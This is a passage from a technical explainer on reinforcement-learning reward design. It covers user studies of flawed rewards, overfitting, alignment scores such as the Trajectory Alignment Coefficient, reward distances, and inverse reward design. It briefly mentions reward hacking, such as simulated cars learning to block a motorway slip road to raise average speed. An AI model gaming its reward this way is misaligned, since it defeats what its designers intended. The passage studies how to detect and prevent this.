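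Lowering P25's 0.3 to 0 would not repair the reward. The long trip would average about −0.20 a step because of the thirst penalty, so waiting, which would average 0, would still be better. Participant P5 noticed this kind of problem during the session, realising that a heavy penalty for being hungry and thirsty was punishing the agent for walking back to the water.

Only 30 percent of participants mentioned rewards adding up. One of them, P23, warned that an agent would rather collect positive rewards at the water than look for food, yet P23's own reward gives 0.5 for every step spent there. Knowing the principle apparently isn't enough without calculating the total, which takes only a few lines. Booth and colleagues think the rewards were invalid mainly because participants neglected accumulation. They note that Knox and Stone had earlier found similar short-sightedness in non-experts who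 trained agents by giving feedback.

The form may have encouraged the habit of grading states by asking for one number per state. Asking participants to rank whole runs might have produced fewer of these errors, though we can't tell from this study.

### Rewards that suit only one learner

Booth and colleagues call a reward overfit if it does better than another reward with the learner used to test it, but worse than that reward across learners in general. The term comes from ordinary machine learning, where an overfit model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones.

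To see how common this might be, the researchers generated 5,196 rewards for Hungry-Thirsty from a fixed set of values, leaving out many that obviously favoured staying at the water. They trained ten agents on each reward with Q-learning, a standard algorithm, and ranked the rewards by how many steps the agents spent fed during training. Then they changed either the discount factor or the learning rate (how far each new experience shifts the agent's estimates) and ranked the rewards again.

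They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree on the order of every pair, −1 if they disagree on every pair, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

| Settings compared | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor 0.8 and 0.5 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 0.11 |

Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.07 means the two rankings agree on between 53 and 54 of every 100 pairs, compared with 50 by chance. One reward gave 0.1 for being fed and not thirsty and −1 for everything else. Agents trained on it with a discount factor of 0.8 were fed for about 47 of the 200 steps in an average training run, compared with about 6 steps when the discount factor was 0.99.

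The learning rate result in the last row, 0.11, is clearer evidence of overfitting than the discount factor results, because changing the discount factor can change which policy is best as well as how easily an agent learns it. The learning rate doesn't affect which policy is best.

Booth and colleagues also compared the top reward at each setting with the top three from another setting, using 1,000 further training runs for each reward. The setting's own top reward did significantly better in 16 of 18 comparisons. Both exceptions involved the same reward from another setting, which gives 0.5 for a fed step and −0.05 for a hungry one. Since every run lasts 200 steps, this reward only rescales the true aim and ranks runs in the same order. It did well when the discount factor changed, but clearly worse than a shaped reward at the higher learning rate, so a correct reward can still suit some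 learners better than others.

Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. The researchers took 107 participant-written rewards that were valid in the easy layouts and trained agents on them with four algorithms. Tau was 0.25 for one of the six pairs of algorithms and at most 0.13 for the other five.

Booth and colleagues counted a participant in the sessions as having overfit if a reward they had discarded clearly outperformed the one they submitted with any of three standard algorithms. Of the 22 participants who tried more than one reward and submitted one that was valid at least in the easy layouts, 15 (68 percent) had overfit. For example, participant P20 discarded a reward that would have kept an agent fed for about 28 steps per run with one of the algorithms, and submitted one that kept it fed for 0.2.

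The 68 percent figure probably overstates overfitting. A reward needed a margin of only four fed steps per 200-step run to count as "clearly" better, and one win with one algorithm was enough. The test also ignored which algorithm the participant had used, so it would count someone as overfitting who had simply picked the worse of two rewards. When Booth and colleagues averaged over the three algorithms instead, 11 of 24 participants (46 percent) had overfit.

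Overfitting undermines comparisons between algorithms. If a team tunes a reward on its own algorithm and then tests a rival algorithm on it, the rival may lose because the reward doesn't suit it. Booth and colleagues recommend writing two rewards, one to define the problem and score the results, and one, treated as a setting, to help a particular algorithm learn. Knox and colleagues had asked driving researchers to separate the two in much the same way.

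People's intuitions about how to automate this trial and error have not been reliable either. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested 30 variations on automated reward design, some from earlier work and some new, and only four clearly helped.

### How far the results carry

The study covers one toy task, and 29 of the 30 participants were students. Engineers with years of practice and more than an hour might do better. But Hungry-Thirsty was easier than ordinary work, because participants had only four numbers to set and could see a graph of the true measure of success. Real tasks usually have more numbers to set, and designers rarely have such a graph. The study was possible only because Booth and colleagues could use that measure to tell which rewards were invalid, and nobody has one for most of what a clinician or a driver cares about.

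Muslimani and colleagues later reused Hungry-Thirsty to test a score for how well a reward matches an expert's preferences. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) studied a harder task, landing a simulated spacecraft. Ten of 11 practitioners again chose reward functions that gave reward along the way as well as for success, though several gave a safe landing by far the largest weight.

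### People outside AI

People with no training in reinforcement learning might do better if they didn't have to write rewards. In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) compared rewards with goals, which are lists of facts that should be true when the task ends. They recruited 30 people online, 21 of whom had never taken an AI course. The tasks were moving a suitcase with a robot, stacking blocks, and driving a passenger in a battery-powered car.

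Fifteen people watched a video of each task and wrote both a goal and a reward that would produce the behaviour shown. They wrote the reward by filling in a grid with the points earned for taking an action while a given fact was true. Rani and colleagues expected goals to be easier to get right, but 21 of 45 rewards (47 percent) were correct, compared with 8 of 45 goals (18 percent). The match with the practitioners' 47 percent is a coincidence, since the tasks and tests were different.

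The most common mistake with goals was to list something that was true during the video but not at the end, such as the robot holding a suitcase it later put down. Rani and colleagues then gave five new people videos that marked when a fact stopped being true. This group got 11 of 15 goals and 10 of 15 rewards right, so the gap disappeared. Rewards may have done better at first mainly because people misunderstood what a goal was.

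Participants still preferred goals. Thirteen of the 15 in the main study found them easier to specify, and specifying a goal took 82 seconds on average, compared with 149 for a reward.

These errors resemble the practitioners' in that both groups wrote down stages of the task, such as holding the suitcase or not being thirsty, alongside its outcome. A goal that includes a stage that has passed is impossible to satisfy, whereas extra points for a stage in a reward can be harmless. Of the 21 correct rewards, 16 contained more non-zero numbers than they needed. But Rani and colleagues used tasks in which the agent could not get stuck in a loop, so nobody could make P25's mistake of rewarding an agent for staying at an intermediate stage indefinitely.

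The other 15 people saw a finished goal or reward and picked which of three videos it would produce. They were right 42 times out of 45 for goals and 41 out of 45 for rewards, when guessing would have given about 15. This is encouraging for having domain experts check rewards that other people wrote, at least simple ones. But choosing from three videos is easier than predicting behaviour unaided. Someone checking P25's reward would have to think of the agent that never leaves the water, or see it in one of the videos.

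## Scoring a reward against an expert's rankings

Someone who couldn't write a reward function, or find the fault in P25's, may still be able to watch two runs and say which was better. In 2025 Muslimani and colleagues used such judgements to define a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. An expert ranks pairs of trajectories, and the reward function ranks the same pairs by their returns. The score measures how well the two rankings agree, from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement, and computing it requires no training.

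### Counting pairs

The coefficient is Kendall's tau-b, a version of Kendall's tau that allows for ties:

σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

Each symbol counts pairs of trajectories:

- P: pairs that the expert and the reward put in the same order
- Q: pairs that they put in opposite orders
- X₀: pairs with equal returns, where the expert prefers one
- Y₀: pairs with different returns, where the expert has no preference

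If there are no ties, the score is the share of agreements minus the share of disagreements. The expert can leave some pairs unranked.

In the earlier driving example, the reward is 10 for a safe arrival, an expected 4 for the gamble, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. Most people would rank staying parked above the gamble but otherwise agree with the reward's order. The two rankings agree on five of the six pairs of outcomes and disagree on one, so the score is (5 − 1) / 6 ≈ 0.67.

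The one disagreement is about risk. If the expert had compared only the arrival, the parked car and the crash, this reward would have received a perfect score. Only the comparisons with the gamble show that the crash penalty is too small. With a penalty above 90 points, the gamble's expected return falls below 0 and the score rises to 1. But a practitioner who sees only 0.67 can't tell which pair is wrong and has to go back to the list.

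The score also doesn't reflect how serious a disagreement is. Every pair has the same weight, so ranking a crash above a parked car lowers the score no more than misordering two nearly identical drives. Suppose a reward gives 1 point for arriving and nothing for anything else. Its returns are 1 for the arrival, 0.9 for the gamble and 0 for both the parked car and the crash. This order matches the expert's on four pairs, reverses one and ties one, which gives 3 / √(6 × 5) ≈ 0.55. The original CARLA reward, which ranks a certain crash above a parked car, still gets 0.33.

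### When shaping leaves the score unchanged

Practitioners often add potential-based shaping, and a useful score shouldn't change when they do, or they would waste time on differences that don't matter. Shaping is guaranteed to preserve the order of two trajectories, and so leave the coefficient unchanged, only if they share a distribution of starting states. The expert should therefore compare runs with a common start, rather than, for example, a drive that begins on a motorway and one that begins in a car park. When Muslimani and colleagues collected trajectories for Hungry-Thirsty, the food-and-water task, they fixed the starting square and the positions of food and water.

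The proof that the coefficient ignores potential-based shaping when runs have a common start assumes that runs never end. Hungry-Thirsty stops after 200 steps, and with a discount factor of 0.99, about 13 percent of the final state's potential is still in the return, which could reverse the order of two runs with similar returns. The coefficient also ignores a constant added to every step, but only if all runs are equally long. In the grid world where each step has a reward of -1, adding 1 to every step would make all routes tie at 0.

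### How many runs an expert has to rank

Ranking 12 trajectories is manageable and puts 66 pairs in order, whereas ranking 1,200 would put 719,400 in order. To test how closely small sets reproduce the results of a large one, Muslimani and colleagues scored 54 rewards for Hungry-Thirsty on sets of different sizes, ranking trajectories by the number of steps the agent was fed instead of asking an expert. They then compared the order of the rewards from each set with the order from 1,200 trajectories. Kendall's tau between the two orders averaged 0.83 for sets of 12, 0.93 for sets of 25 and 0.98 for sets of 100.

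Twelve trajectories are therefore enough for a rough sort, at least in a task this small, but results for sets of 12 varied a good deal, with a standard deviation of about 0.1. The small sets also came from the same kind of partly trained agents as the large one, so both would miss any behaviour that these agents never show. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* found that, in racing, the score was reliable only when the set of preferences was large enough.

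### Choosing between two rewards

Muslimani and colleagues then tested whether the score helps people choose a reward. They recruited 11 practitioners who had all done research in reinforcement learning. The participants played Hungry-Thirsty and watched clips of 12 trajectories, ranked in an order that the researchers said was a domain expert's. They then saw two rewards at a time and picked the one that better matched the expert's preferences. Each person did this with the rewards alone, with the coefficient for each reward, and with the coefficient plus a plot of where the two rankings differed.

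| | Rewards only | With score | With score and plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better reward chosen | 65% | 93% | 95% |
| Workload (1 to 7) | 3.19 | 1.96 | 1.83 |
| Average time | 661 s | 334 s | 393 s |

The better reward was the one whose agents spent more steps fed after training, averaged over three algorithms and a range of settings. Six of the 11 participants did no better than chance (50%) when they saw only the rewards. Another participant found it "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess", but was one of three who chose correctly every time without the score. All three were also faster with the rewards alone than with the score and plot.

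The differences in time were not statistically significant, and they exclude the time an expert would need to rank the trajectories. A practitioner might save five minutes on the choice but first need an hour of a clinician's time for the rankings.

More seriously, no human expert ranked the trajectories. The researchers ranked them by the number of steps fed, the same measure that decided which reward was better. The score therefore measured how well each reward agreed with the answer key, so a participant could do well just by picking the reward with the higher score.

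The choices were also between working and failing rewards. In 11 of the 12 pairs, agents trained on the better reward were fed for 30 to 52 steps per run on average, and agents trained on the worse one for fewer than 2. One bad reward looks harmless. It gives 1 point for every fed step, as the true aim does, but also 0.2 for being hungry and not thirsty, so an agent can collect points by staying at the water. The study is good evidence that practitioners miss faults like this when checking by eye, and that a ranking of 12 trajectories can catch them without training any agents. It is weaker evidence about close choices, or about experts whose preferences are inconsistent.

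### Tuning eight weights

In 2026 Muslimani and colleagues gave another 11 practitioners the harder task of setting the weights for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to land between two flags. Its reward has eight weighted terms, which cover distance to the pad, speed, tilt, leg contact, the two kinds of engine, crashes and safe landings.

This time the preferences came from a person, one of the authors, who watched 148 pairs of clips and picked the better run in each. Participants saw 15 of these pairs. Whenever they changed a weight, the screen showed the new return for both runs in each pair. Six participants also saw the coefficient. The other five could have counted for themselves the pairs where the returns disagreed with the preferences, so the coefficient saved the six from counting but gave them no new information about any pair.

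The researchers trained agents on each participant's final reward and recorded how often the spacecraft touched down on the pad.

| Group | Final score | Landed on pad | Adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without score | 0.68 | 0% | 8 |
| Without score | 0.61 | 0% | 21 |
| Without score | 0.24 | 0% | 79 |
| Without score | 0.41 | 0% | 54 |
| Without score | 0.64 | 99% | 86 |
| With score | 0.75 | 60% | 19 |
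| With score | 0.62 | 100% | 5 |
| With score | 0.42 | 0% | 16 |
| With score | 0.73 | 17% | 55 |
| With score | 0.76 | 100% | 80 |
| With score | 0.81 | 99% | 89 |

The average landing rate was 0.63 with the score and 0.20 without it. Participants with the score also reported a lower workload (2.8 against 4.1) and made fewer adjustments on average (44 against 50).

The 0.20 comes entirely from one of the five participants without the score. The other four wrote rewards that never produced a landing on the pad, and one more success would have doubled the group's average. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.042), but only on a one-sided test, which assumes in advance that the score can't do harm. A two-sided test would give about 0.08. The result is promising, but a few more participants could easily change it.

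The table also casts doubt on how well the score predicts training results. An agent trained on a reward that scored 0.68 never landed on the pad, while one trained on a reward that scored 0.62 always did. Lunar Lander's default reward, which the participants were trying to do without, also scores 0.62 on the author's preferences, and an agent trained on it lands every time.

There are at least two reasons for this. First, the author also ranked failures, for example preferring a quick crash to a long hover that ended in a crash anyway, because the quick crash saved fuel. A reward can get many of these pairs wrong and still make landing the best option. Second, a reward can rank runs well but be hard to learn from. One participant gave 1,000 points for a safe landing and nothing for anything else. This reward scored 0.73, but agents trained on it landed only 17 percent of the time, probably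 because untrained agents rarely land safely. Popov and colleagues had the same difficulty with the brick-stacking arm, and ranking finished runs can't reveal it.

### Training on the score

Even with the score, participants needed 44 adjustments, so Muslimani and colleagues tried having a computer adjust the weights. Standard methods change each weight slightly in whichever direction improves a measure. The coefficient doesn't work for this, because a slight change usually reorders no pairs and leaves the score exactly where it was. Their alternative, Soft-TAC, replaces the count with a smooth curve:

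Soft-TAC = average over all pairs of y × tanh(α(G₁ − G₂))

Here y is 1 if the expert prefers the first trajectory and −1 if the expert prefers the second, and G₁ and G₂ are the two returns. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, and α sets how steeply. A pair adds nearly 1 if its returns are far apart and match the expert's order, nearly −1 if they are far apart in the wrong order, and something in between if they are close. As α grows, Soft-TAC approaches the coefficient, if there are no ties. Training minimises 1 − Soft-TAC.

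The usual method, cross-entropy, treats the difference in returns as a prediction of which trajectory the person will choose. It penalises confident mistakes without limit, so a single wrong label can have a large effect. In a toy example, Muslimani and colleagues learned one weight w for a reward of w times an item's value. Four comparisons correctly preferred the item whose value was higher by 1, and a fifth wrongly preferred an item worth 2 to one worth 4. Under cross-entropy, the four correct labels and the wrong one balance when

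4 / (1 + eʷ) = 2 / (1 + e⁻²ʷ)

which gives w ≈ 0.53. Under Soft-TAC, the influence of the wrong label fades as w grows, and the weight had reached about 2.3 when training stopped.

Both weights rank all the items correctly, so the difference between them is harmless on its own. It matters when the reward has other terms with fixed weights, because a larger w then makes this term count for more.

Muslimani and colleagues also prove that the best reward under Soft-TAC stays the same when some labels are wrong, as long as each label is more likely right than wrong and some available reward fits all the correct labels. The proof applies in the limit as α approaches infinity, but α was 1 in the experiments.

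On Lunar Lander, agents trained on rewards learned from the author's 148 preferences landed on the pad 70 percent of the time with Soft-TAC and 50 percent with cross-entropy. With ten runs of each, this difference was not significant. The learned rewards scored between 0.81 and 0.88, well above the default reward's 0.62, but agents trained on the default landed more often.

The clearest gain came in Gran Turismo 7, a realistic racing game. To teach fast driving, the researchers labelled the faster lap in each of 1,429 pairs of laps by the game's built-in drivers. They then learned only the weight on progress along the track and kept the rest of the reward fixed. Soft-TAC set this weight to about 7 and cross-entropy set it to 0.5, compared with a default of 1. Across 552 cars, the best laps averaged 270.7 seconds with Soft-TAC, 277.7 with cross-entropy and 276.0 with the default reward.

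The researchers also learned weights for overtaking and collisions from 118 preferences, which experts gave by ranking videos of races from most aggressive to most timid. Agents that learned the aggressive style had about 24 collisions per race, compared with 9 under the default reward, but they attempted no more overtakes and finished no higher. The timid agents had about one collision, compared with 4.4, and finished further back. For every method, the researchers picked the policies that showed the intended style most strongly, so a typical policy would probably show it less.

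The two rewards for fast driving had nearly equal coefficients, 0.97 and 0.965, yet their laps differed by seven seconds. The Soft-TAC rewards for timid driving scored about −0.27, which means they ranked roughly 63 percent of pairs differently from the experts, but they still produced timid driving. Their coefficients were probably negative because training could change only two weights, and the fixed terms, such as progress, still favoured faster runs. A practitioner who used the coefficient alone would have rejected these timid-driving rewards.

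### Distances between rewards, and a pass-or-fail test

Other methods measure the distance between two reward functions. If one is known to be correct, the distance shows how far off the other is.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC. It compares what two rewards give for individual steps, after removing any potential-based shaping from both. For a step from state s to s' by action a, the corrected reward is

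C(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S, A, S')]

S, S' and A are states and actions drawn at random, and E is the average over them. If shaping adds γΦ(s') to the first term, it subtracts the same amount from the second, so the two cancel. The distance is √((1 − ρ) / 2), where ρ is the correlation between the two corrected rewards. This distance is 0 for rewards that differ only in scale and shaping, and 1 for exact opposites.

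A small EPIC distance between a reward and the correct one limits how much a policy can lose by optimising that reward instead, provided the steps used to compare the two rewards cover the steps the policies take. But Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that a correct reward is rarely available outside benchmarks. They suggest comparing several learned rewards and trusting the largest group that agrees, though all the rewards in that group can share the same mistake.

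Because EPIC draws states at random, some of the steps it uses are impossible, such as a home robot teleporting across a room. A reward learned from data can give any value for such a step. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) introduces a distance called DARD, which uses a model of the environment to draw steps that are roughly possible. DARD therefore needs that model as well as a correct reward.

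*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) introduces a third family of distances. A STARC distance is 0 exactly when two rewards rank all policies the same way. Otherwise, it gives both an upper and a lower bound on worst-case regret, the largest loss of true return that could result from using the wrong reward to choose between two policies. On 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, one STARC distance had a correlation of 0.86 with regret, compared with 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD.

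STARC distances are harder to estimate in continuous tasks. For a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance between the true reward and a harmlessly shaped copy was 0.90, when it should have been 0. The estimated distance to the exact opposite of the true reward was 1.71, so the estimates ranked the two rewards correctly, but a practitioner could learn little from the 0.90 alone.

In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) designed a short "driver's test" for trained agents. The tester asks a few well-chosen questions, such as which of two trajectories the agent prefers. An agent passes the exact version if every policy that is best under its own reward is also best under the tester's. The test works if the agent acts optimally, its reward is a weighted sum of features that the tester also uses, and the tester's reward is explicit. For testers who can't write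 down their reward, Brown and colleagues suggest first inferring it from the tester's preferences.

A test like this can pass a reward that ranks only the best outcome correctly. Gleave and colleagues describe a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and a reward that ranks them A, C, B. The agent correctly goes to A, but if A becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the worst of the three. The coefficient for this reward is (2 − 1) / 3 ≈ 0.33, which would prompt a closer look. Muslimani and colleagues add that the order of the lesser outcomes matters while an agent is learning, because it produces them for much of that time.

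| Method | What it needs | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Alignment Coefficient | An expert's ranking of some trajectories | A score from −1 to 1 |
| EPIC | A correct reward and a broad sample of steps | A distance from 0 to 1 |
| DARD | The same, plus a model of the environment | A distance from 0 to 1 |
| STARC | A correct reward and samples from the environment | A distance, with limits on regret |
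| Value alignment verification | The tester's own reward, stated or inferred, and an agent to question | Pass or fail |

Researchers who have a correct reward can also use it to produce the ranking for the coefficient. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues evaluate their learned rewards this way. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) does the same for rewards that five methods learned for a simulated walking robot, which scored between 0.26 and 0.72.

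Skalse and colleagues raise a general objection to testing a reward on fixed data that also applies to the coefficient. Training pushes the policy towards whatever the reward overvalues, and the data may not include that behaviour, just as it probably would not have included the CoastRunners lagoon. A practitioner can partly fix this by training a policy, adding its runs to the expert's set and computing the score again, but this requires the training that the coefficient otherwise avoids.

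## Treating the written reward as evidence of what was meant

Scores and distances help a practitioner reject a bad reward before training. Some faults will still get through, so another line of work changes how the system uses the reward. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) point out that a designer writes a reward with certain situations in mind, so the reward is good evidence of what the designer wants in those situations but weak evidence elsewhere. They propose that the system work out which true objectives would explain the written reward, and act cautiously where those objectives differ.

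The premise fits the food-and-water study, where about half the practitioners' rewards failed once food and water were far apart. Rewards found by a program can fail in the same way. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), an automated search found a reward that helped agents learn the training tasks. When the environment included a reset action that was absent during the search, agents trained on that reward learned less than agents with no added reward.

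### A map without lava

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine an engineer, Alice, who builds a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass where it can. She expects only dirt and grass, so her reward has no penalty for lava. The robot then comes to lava, and the shortest route runs through it.

Their method assumes that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it leads to good behaviour in the training environment, as judged by the true objective. In symbols,

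P(written reward | w) ∝ exp(β × w·φ)

Here w is the list of true weights, one for each feature, such as squares of grass crossed. φ lists the total of each feature that the robot collects on the training map when it follows the written reward, so w·φ is the true return of that behaviour. The number β sets how competent the designer is, and at β = 0 the written reward would be no evidence about w.

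Bayes' rule turns this round to give the probability of each true objective:

P(w | written reward) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × w·φ) / Z(w)

The prior P(w) is how plausible w was before anyone wrote a reward. Z(w) adds up the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written. Without Z(w), the formula would favour any w that gives high returns to everything.

For example, suppose the training map has two routes to the target, one over six squares of dirt and one over three squares of grass. Alice could have written only two rewards, one for each route, and she wrote the one that produces the dirt route. Each square of dirt subtracts 1 point, and β is 1.

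- If grass truly costs 3 a square, the routes are worth −6 and −9, and the chance of Alice writing what she wrote is e⁻⁶ / (e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁹) ≈ 0.95.
- If grass truly costs 1 a square, the routes are worth −6 and −3, and the chance is e⁻⁶ / (e⁻⁶ + e⁻³) ≈ 0.05.

If both penalties were equally plausible beforehand, the larger one is now about 20 times as likely as the smaller. But neither route crosses lava, so the lava weight is multiplied by zero in every term. Alice is equally likely to write this reward whether the lava weight is −10 or +10, so the formula leaves the prior for lava unchanged.

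### Planning for the worst weight

Uncertainty about lava affects the robot's behavior only if its planning takes that uncertainty into account. Suppose the new map has a short route over three squares of dirt and two of lava, and a long route over nine squares of dirt. The prior assigns equal probability to lava weights of −10, 0 and 10.

| Lava weight used | Short route | Long route | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
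| 0, as written | −3 | −9 | Short |
| Average of the three (0) | −3 | −9 | Short |
| Worst of the three (−10) | −23 | −9 | Long |

Planning with the average reward sends the robot into the lava, just as the written reward does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore choose the route that does best under the worst plausible weights. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which learns from demonstrations instead of a written reward, has a similar example. Under the average reward, crossing an unknown square is worth 8.0 and going round it is worth 5.2. Subtracting two standard deviations cuts the value of crossing to 2.7, so the agent goes round.

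The drawback is that the robot avoids anything unfamiliar, including things its designer would like. If the red squares were gold worth 10 points each, the short route would earn 17 points, but the robot would still take the long one.

A pessimistic plan also depends on which reference point scores 0. If the designer measures every option relative to one particular option, that option scores 0 under every weight, and the planner picks it unless another option beats it under every weight. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points, and the best was the average features from the training map, which makes the robot favour behaviour similar to what it did there.

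In the experiments, the training map was 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and the test maps were 5 percent lava. When the terrain was labelled, the cautious robot entered lava less often than one that followed the written reward literally. In a second version, the robot had two sensors that always agreed during training. On the test maps, some squares looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other, and the cautious robot went to the target that both sensors recognised.

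A harder version had no label for lava, only 50 sensor readings per square. The researchers fitted a reward to 1,000 examples of safe terrain, so lava received an arbitrary value. The cautious robot still avoided lava about as well as it had with labels. But when the reward used the output of a terrain classifier, both robots did worse, partly because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

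No person designed a reward in any of these tests. In the labelled versions, the researchers drew the written reward at random. The results support the cautious planning, but they can't show whether people make mistakes the way the formula assumes.

### One reward for each environment

People did write the rewards in a follow-up by Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*. Designers usually tune one reward until it works in several environments at once, and a change that fixes one environment often breaks another. Ratner and colleagues let the designer write a separate reward for each, then combine them:

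P(w | all written rewards) ∝ P(w) × P(reward 1 | w) × P(reward 2 | w) × …

The written numbers don't have to agree, because the formula uses only the behaviour that each reward produces. An environment without a vase multiplies the probability of every possible vase weight by the same amount, so the environments that contain one determine that weight.

Thirty people recruited online used sliders to set weights for five grid worlds. Another 60 did so for a seven-joint robot arm that had to move around a person, a vase and a table. Everyone used both methods. The researchers showed participants the trajectory to aim for, which came from a hidden true reward. They then measured regret, the true return lost, in new environments.

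Averaged over the two studies, writing separate rewards took 51.4 percent less time and led to 69.8 percent less regret than writing a joint one. Ratings for ease of use were 84.6 percent higher. In the grid-world study, those ratings were 5.49 for the separate method and 2.35 for the joint one. The separate method always came first in that study, so any benefit from practice would have gone to the joint method.

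Some of the improvement could have come from the inference rather than from dividing the work. To check, Ratner and colleagues applied the same inference to the joint rewards. Regret fell, but it stayed significantly higher than with separate rewards.

Three further experiments, with 80 people each, found smaller gains, averaging 25.7 percent less time and 43.6 percent less regret. Designing a separate reward for each environment helped most when each contained three or four of the five terrain types. Both methods were easy when each environment contained only two types, and when each contained all five, designing a reward for one environment was as hard as designing one for all of them together. The time saving was clear with five environments but not with three, seven or nine.

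This is encouraging for domain experts, since participants needed no background in robotics. But they only had to reproduce a trajectory on the screen. A clinician or driver would first have to decide what good behaviour looks like in each case, and the study doesn't measure how hard that is.

### Finding the situations that matter

A written reward shows what its designer thinks is best in training, but little about how they rank the other options. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a shopper whose program correctly picks a $7 nonstop flight. The shopper dislikes overnight flights but forgot to penalise them, and the program's choice doesn't reveal this. In the paper's method, the shopper chooses between two deliberately limited rewards, one that would pick a $6 overnight flight and one that would pick an $8 daytime flight. With simulated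 designers, a series of such questions led to lower regret in new environments than inverse reward design alone.

He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, change the environment instead of the list of rewards. Their program proposes a driving scene, the designer sees what the car does there and revises the reward, and the program updates its estimate of the true weights. To choose the next scene, it calculates

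information gain = uncertainty now − expected uncertainty after the designer's answer

The useful scenes are those where plausible rewards lead to different drives, because the answer adds nothing if they all produce the same one. In many of these scenes, the current reward turns out to be wrong.

They tested this on a simulated car merging into the left lane of a three-lane road, past two other cars and two traffic cones. The reward had six weighted features. With simulated designers, regret fell faster than when the program picked scenes at random or those with the most nearby obstacles. One useful scene was a fairly empty road where the car still crashed.

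Fourteen robotics experts from the researchers' university then designed rewards over four rounds with each method. In new scenes, He and Dragan counted seven kinds of violation, including collisions, speeding and leaving the road. The rewards designed with their method led to the fewest violations on average.

Some of the proposed scenes that experts rated worst had no violations. In several, the car narrowly missed another vehicle. An automatic search for crashes, which companies already use, would not have found these scenes. An expert who sees a near miss can decide how close is too close, which is hard to do without an example.

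### Where the inference fails

The method can go badly wrong if the written reward already produces bad behaviour in training. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* makes this objection and uses four tasks where this happens. In one, a reward for average traffic speed leads automated cars to block a motorway slip road so nobody else can join. Inverse reward design would count the blocked road as evidence that the designer wanted it blocked. P25's agent, which never left the water, would mislead it in the same way. The formula allows for random errors, but many practitioners made the same mistake, ignoring how rewards add up. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that handling systematic errors would require a better model of the designer.

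Designers can also be wrong about the world. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) describes a designer who mixes up two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe state. Any reward the designer would accept sends the system to the unsafe state, so no single reward both seems right to the designer and works in reality. This happens because the reward is for pressing a switch. A reward for reaching the safe state would still work despite the designer's mistake, which is a good reason to reward outcomes.

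Mechergui and Sreedharan also report that inverse reward design violated the designer's expectations in almost all of their grid-world tests. However, they tested a simplified version that skipped calculating probabilities because doing so took too much computation, so their result is weak evidence against the original method.

Computing Z(w) is a real obstacle because it requires working out what the robot would do under every reward the designer might have written. Even with approximations, He and Dragan's program compares 500 possible rewards in 64 candidate scenes, which means solving 32,000 planning problems for each proposal. This takes four minutes because their simple car model lets the computer solve hundreds of problems at a time. Solving them one by one, at the speed they report, would take about three and a half hours. The method would be impractical if each problem required a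 reinforcement learning run.

The inference also can't recover something that the features don't measure. The robot without a lava label could avoid lava only because lava changed its sensor readings. If the data don't reflect a patient's pain, no weighting of the existing features can represent it. He and Dragan's method lets the designer add a feature partway through, but the program must then reinterpret all the earlier rewards. Someone still has to notice what is missing, although some robots can ask about features they may have missed.

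### Larger tasks

No work from 2025 or 2026 appears to have scaled up the original inference, but several projects have applied parts of the idea to larger problems. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) comes closest. It considers every reward whose correlation with the written reward is r in the situations an existing policy visits, and trains a new policy to do well under the worst of these rewards. Outside those situations, the correlation doesn't limit how bad the worst reward can be, so unfamiliar states are risky for the same reason as lava.

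For policies that stay within those situations, they prove that the true reward improves on the reference policy by at least

r × A − √(1 − r²) × √(D − A²)

A is the gain in written reward, and D measures how far the new policy's behaviour departs from the reference policy's. Both rewards are scaled to have a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy. With A = 1 and D = 2, the guaranteed improvement is 0.46 if r is 0.9, but slightly below zero if r is 0.7.

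Much therefore depends on r, and Liu and colleagues say there is no principled way to choose it. They used values ranging from 0.3 for traffic control to 0.9 for giving insulin. Across five tasks, which also included pandemic policy and fine-tuning a language model, their policies had better worst-case returns than those from an earlier method and did about as well on the true reward. A version that used a list of known features lost some of its advantage when the true reward depended on features missing from the list.

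*Repairing Reward Functions* handles four of the same tasks by asking for preferences instead of a prior. Its authors think a prior is hard for stakeholders to supply. The method compares runs from the current policy with runs from a reference policy and mainly lowers rewards that were too high. The preferences were simulated, so the method still needs to be tested with people.

*CRED* (2026) also searches for revealing environments, varying features such as terrain and obstacles to find the most informative pair of trajectories for a person to compare. *AssistanceZero* (2025) has an assistant help a person build in a game like Minecraft while uncertain which of about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals the person has. That is far more than in the lava experiments, but the assistant learns from working alongside the person, who never writes a reward.

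## Drafting a reward from a plain-language brief

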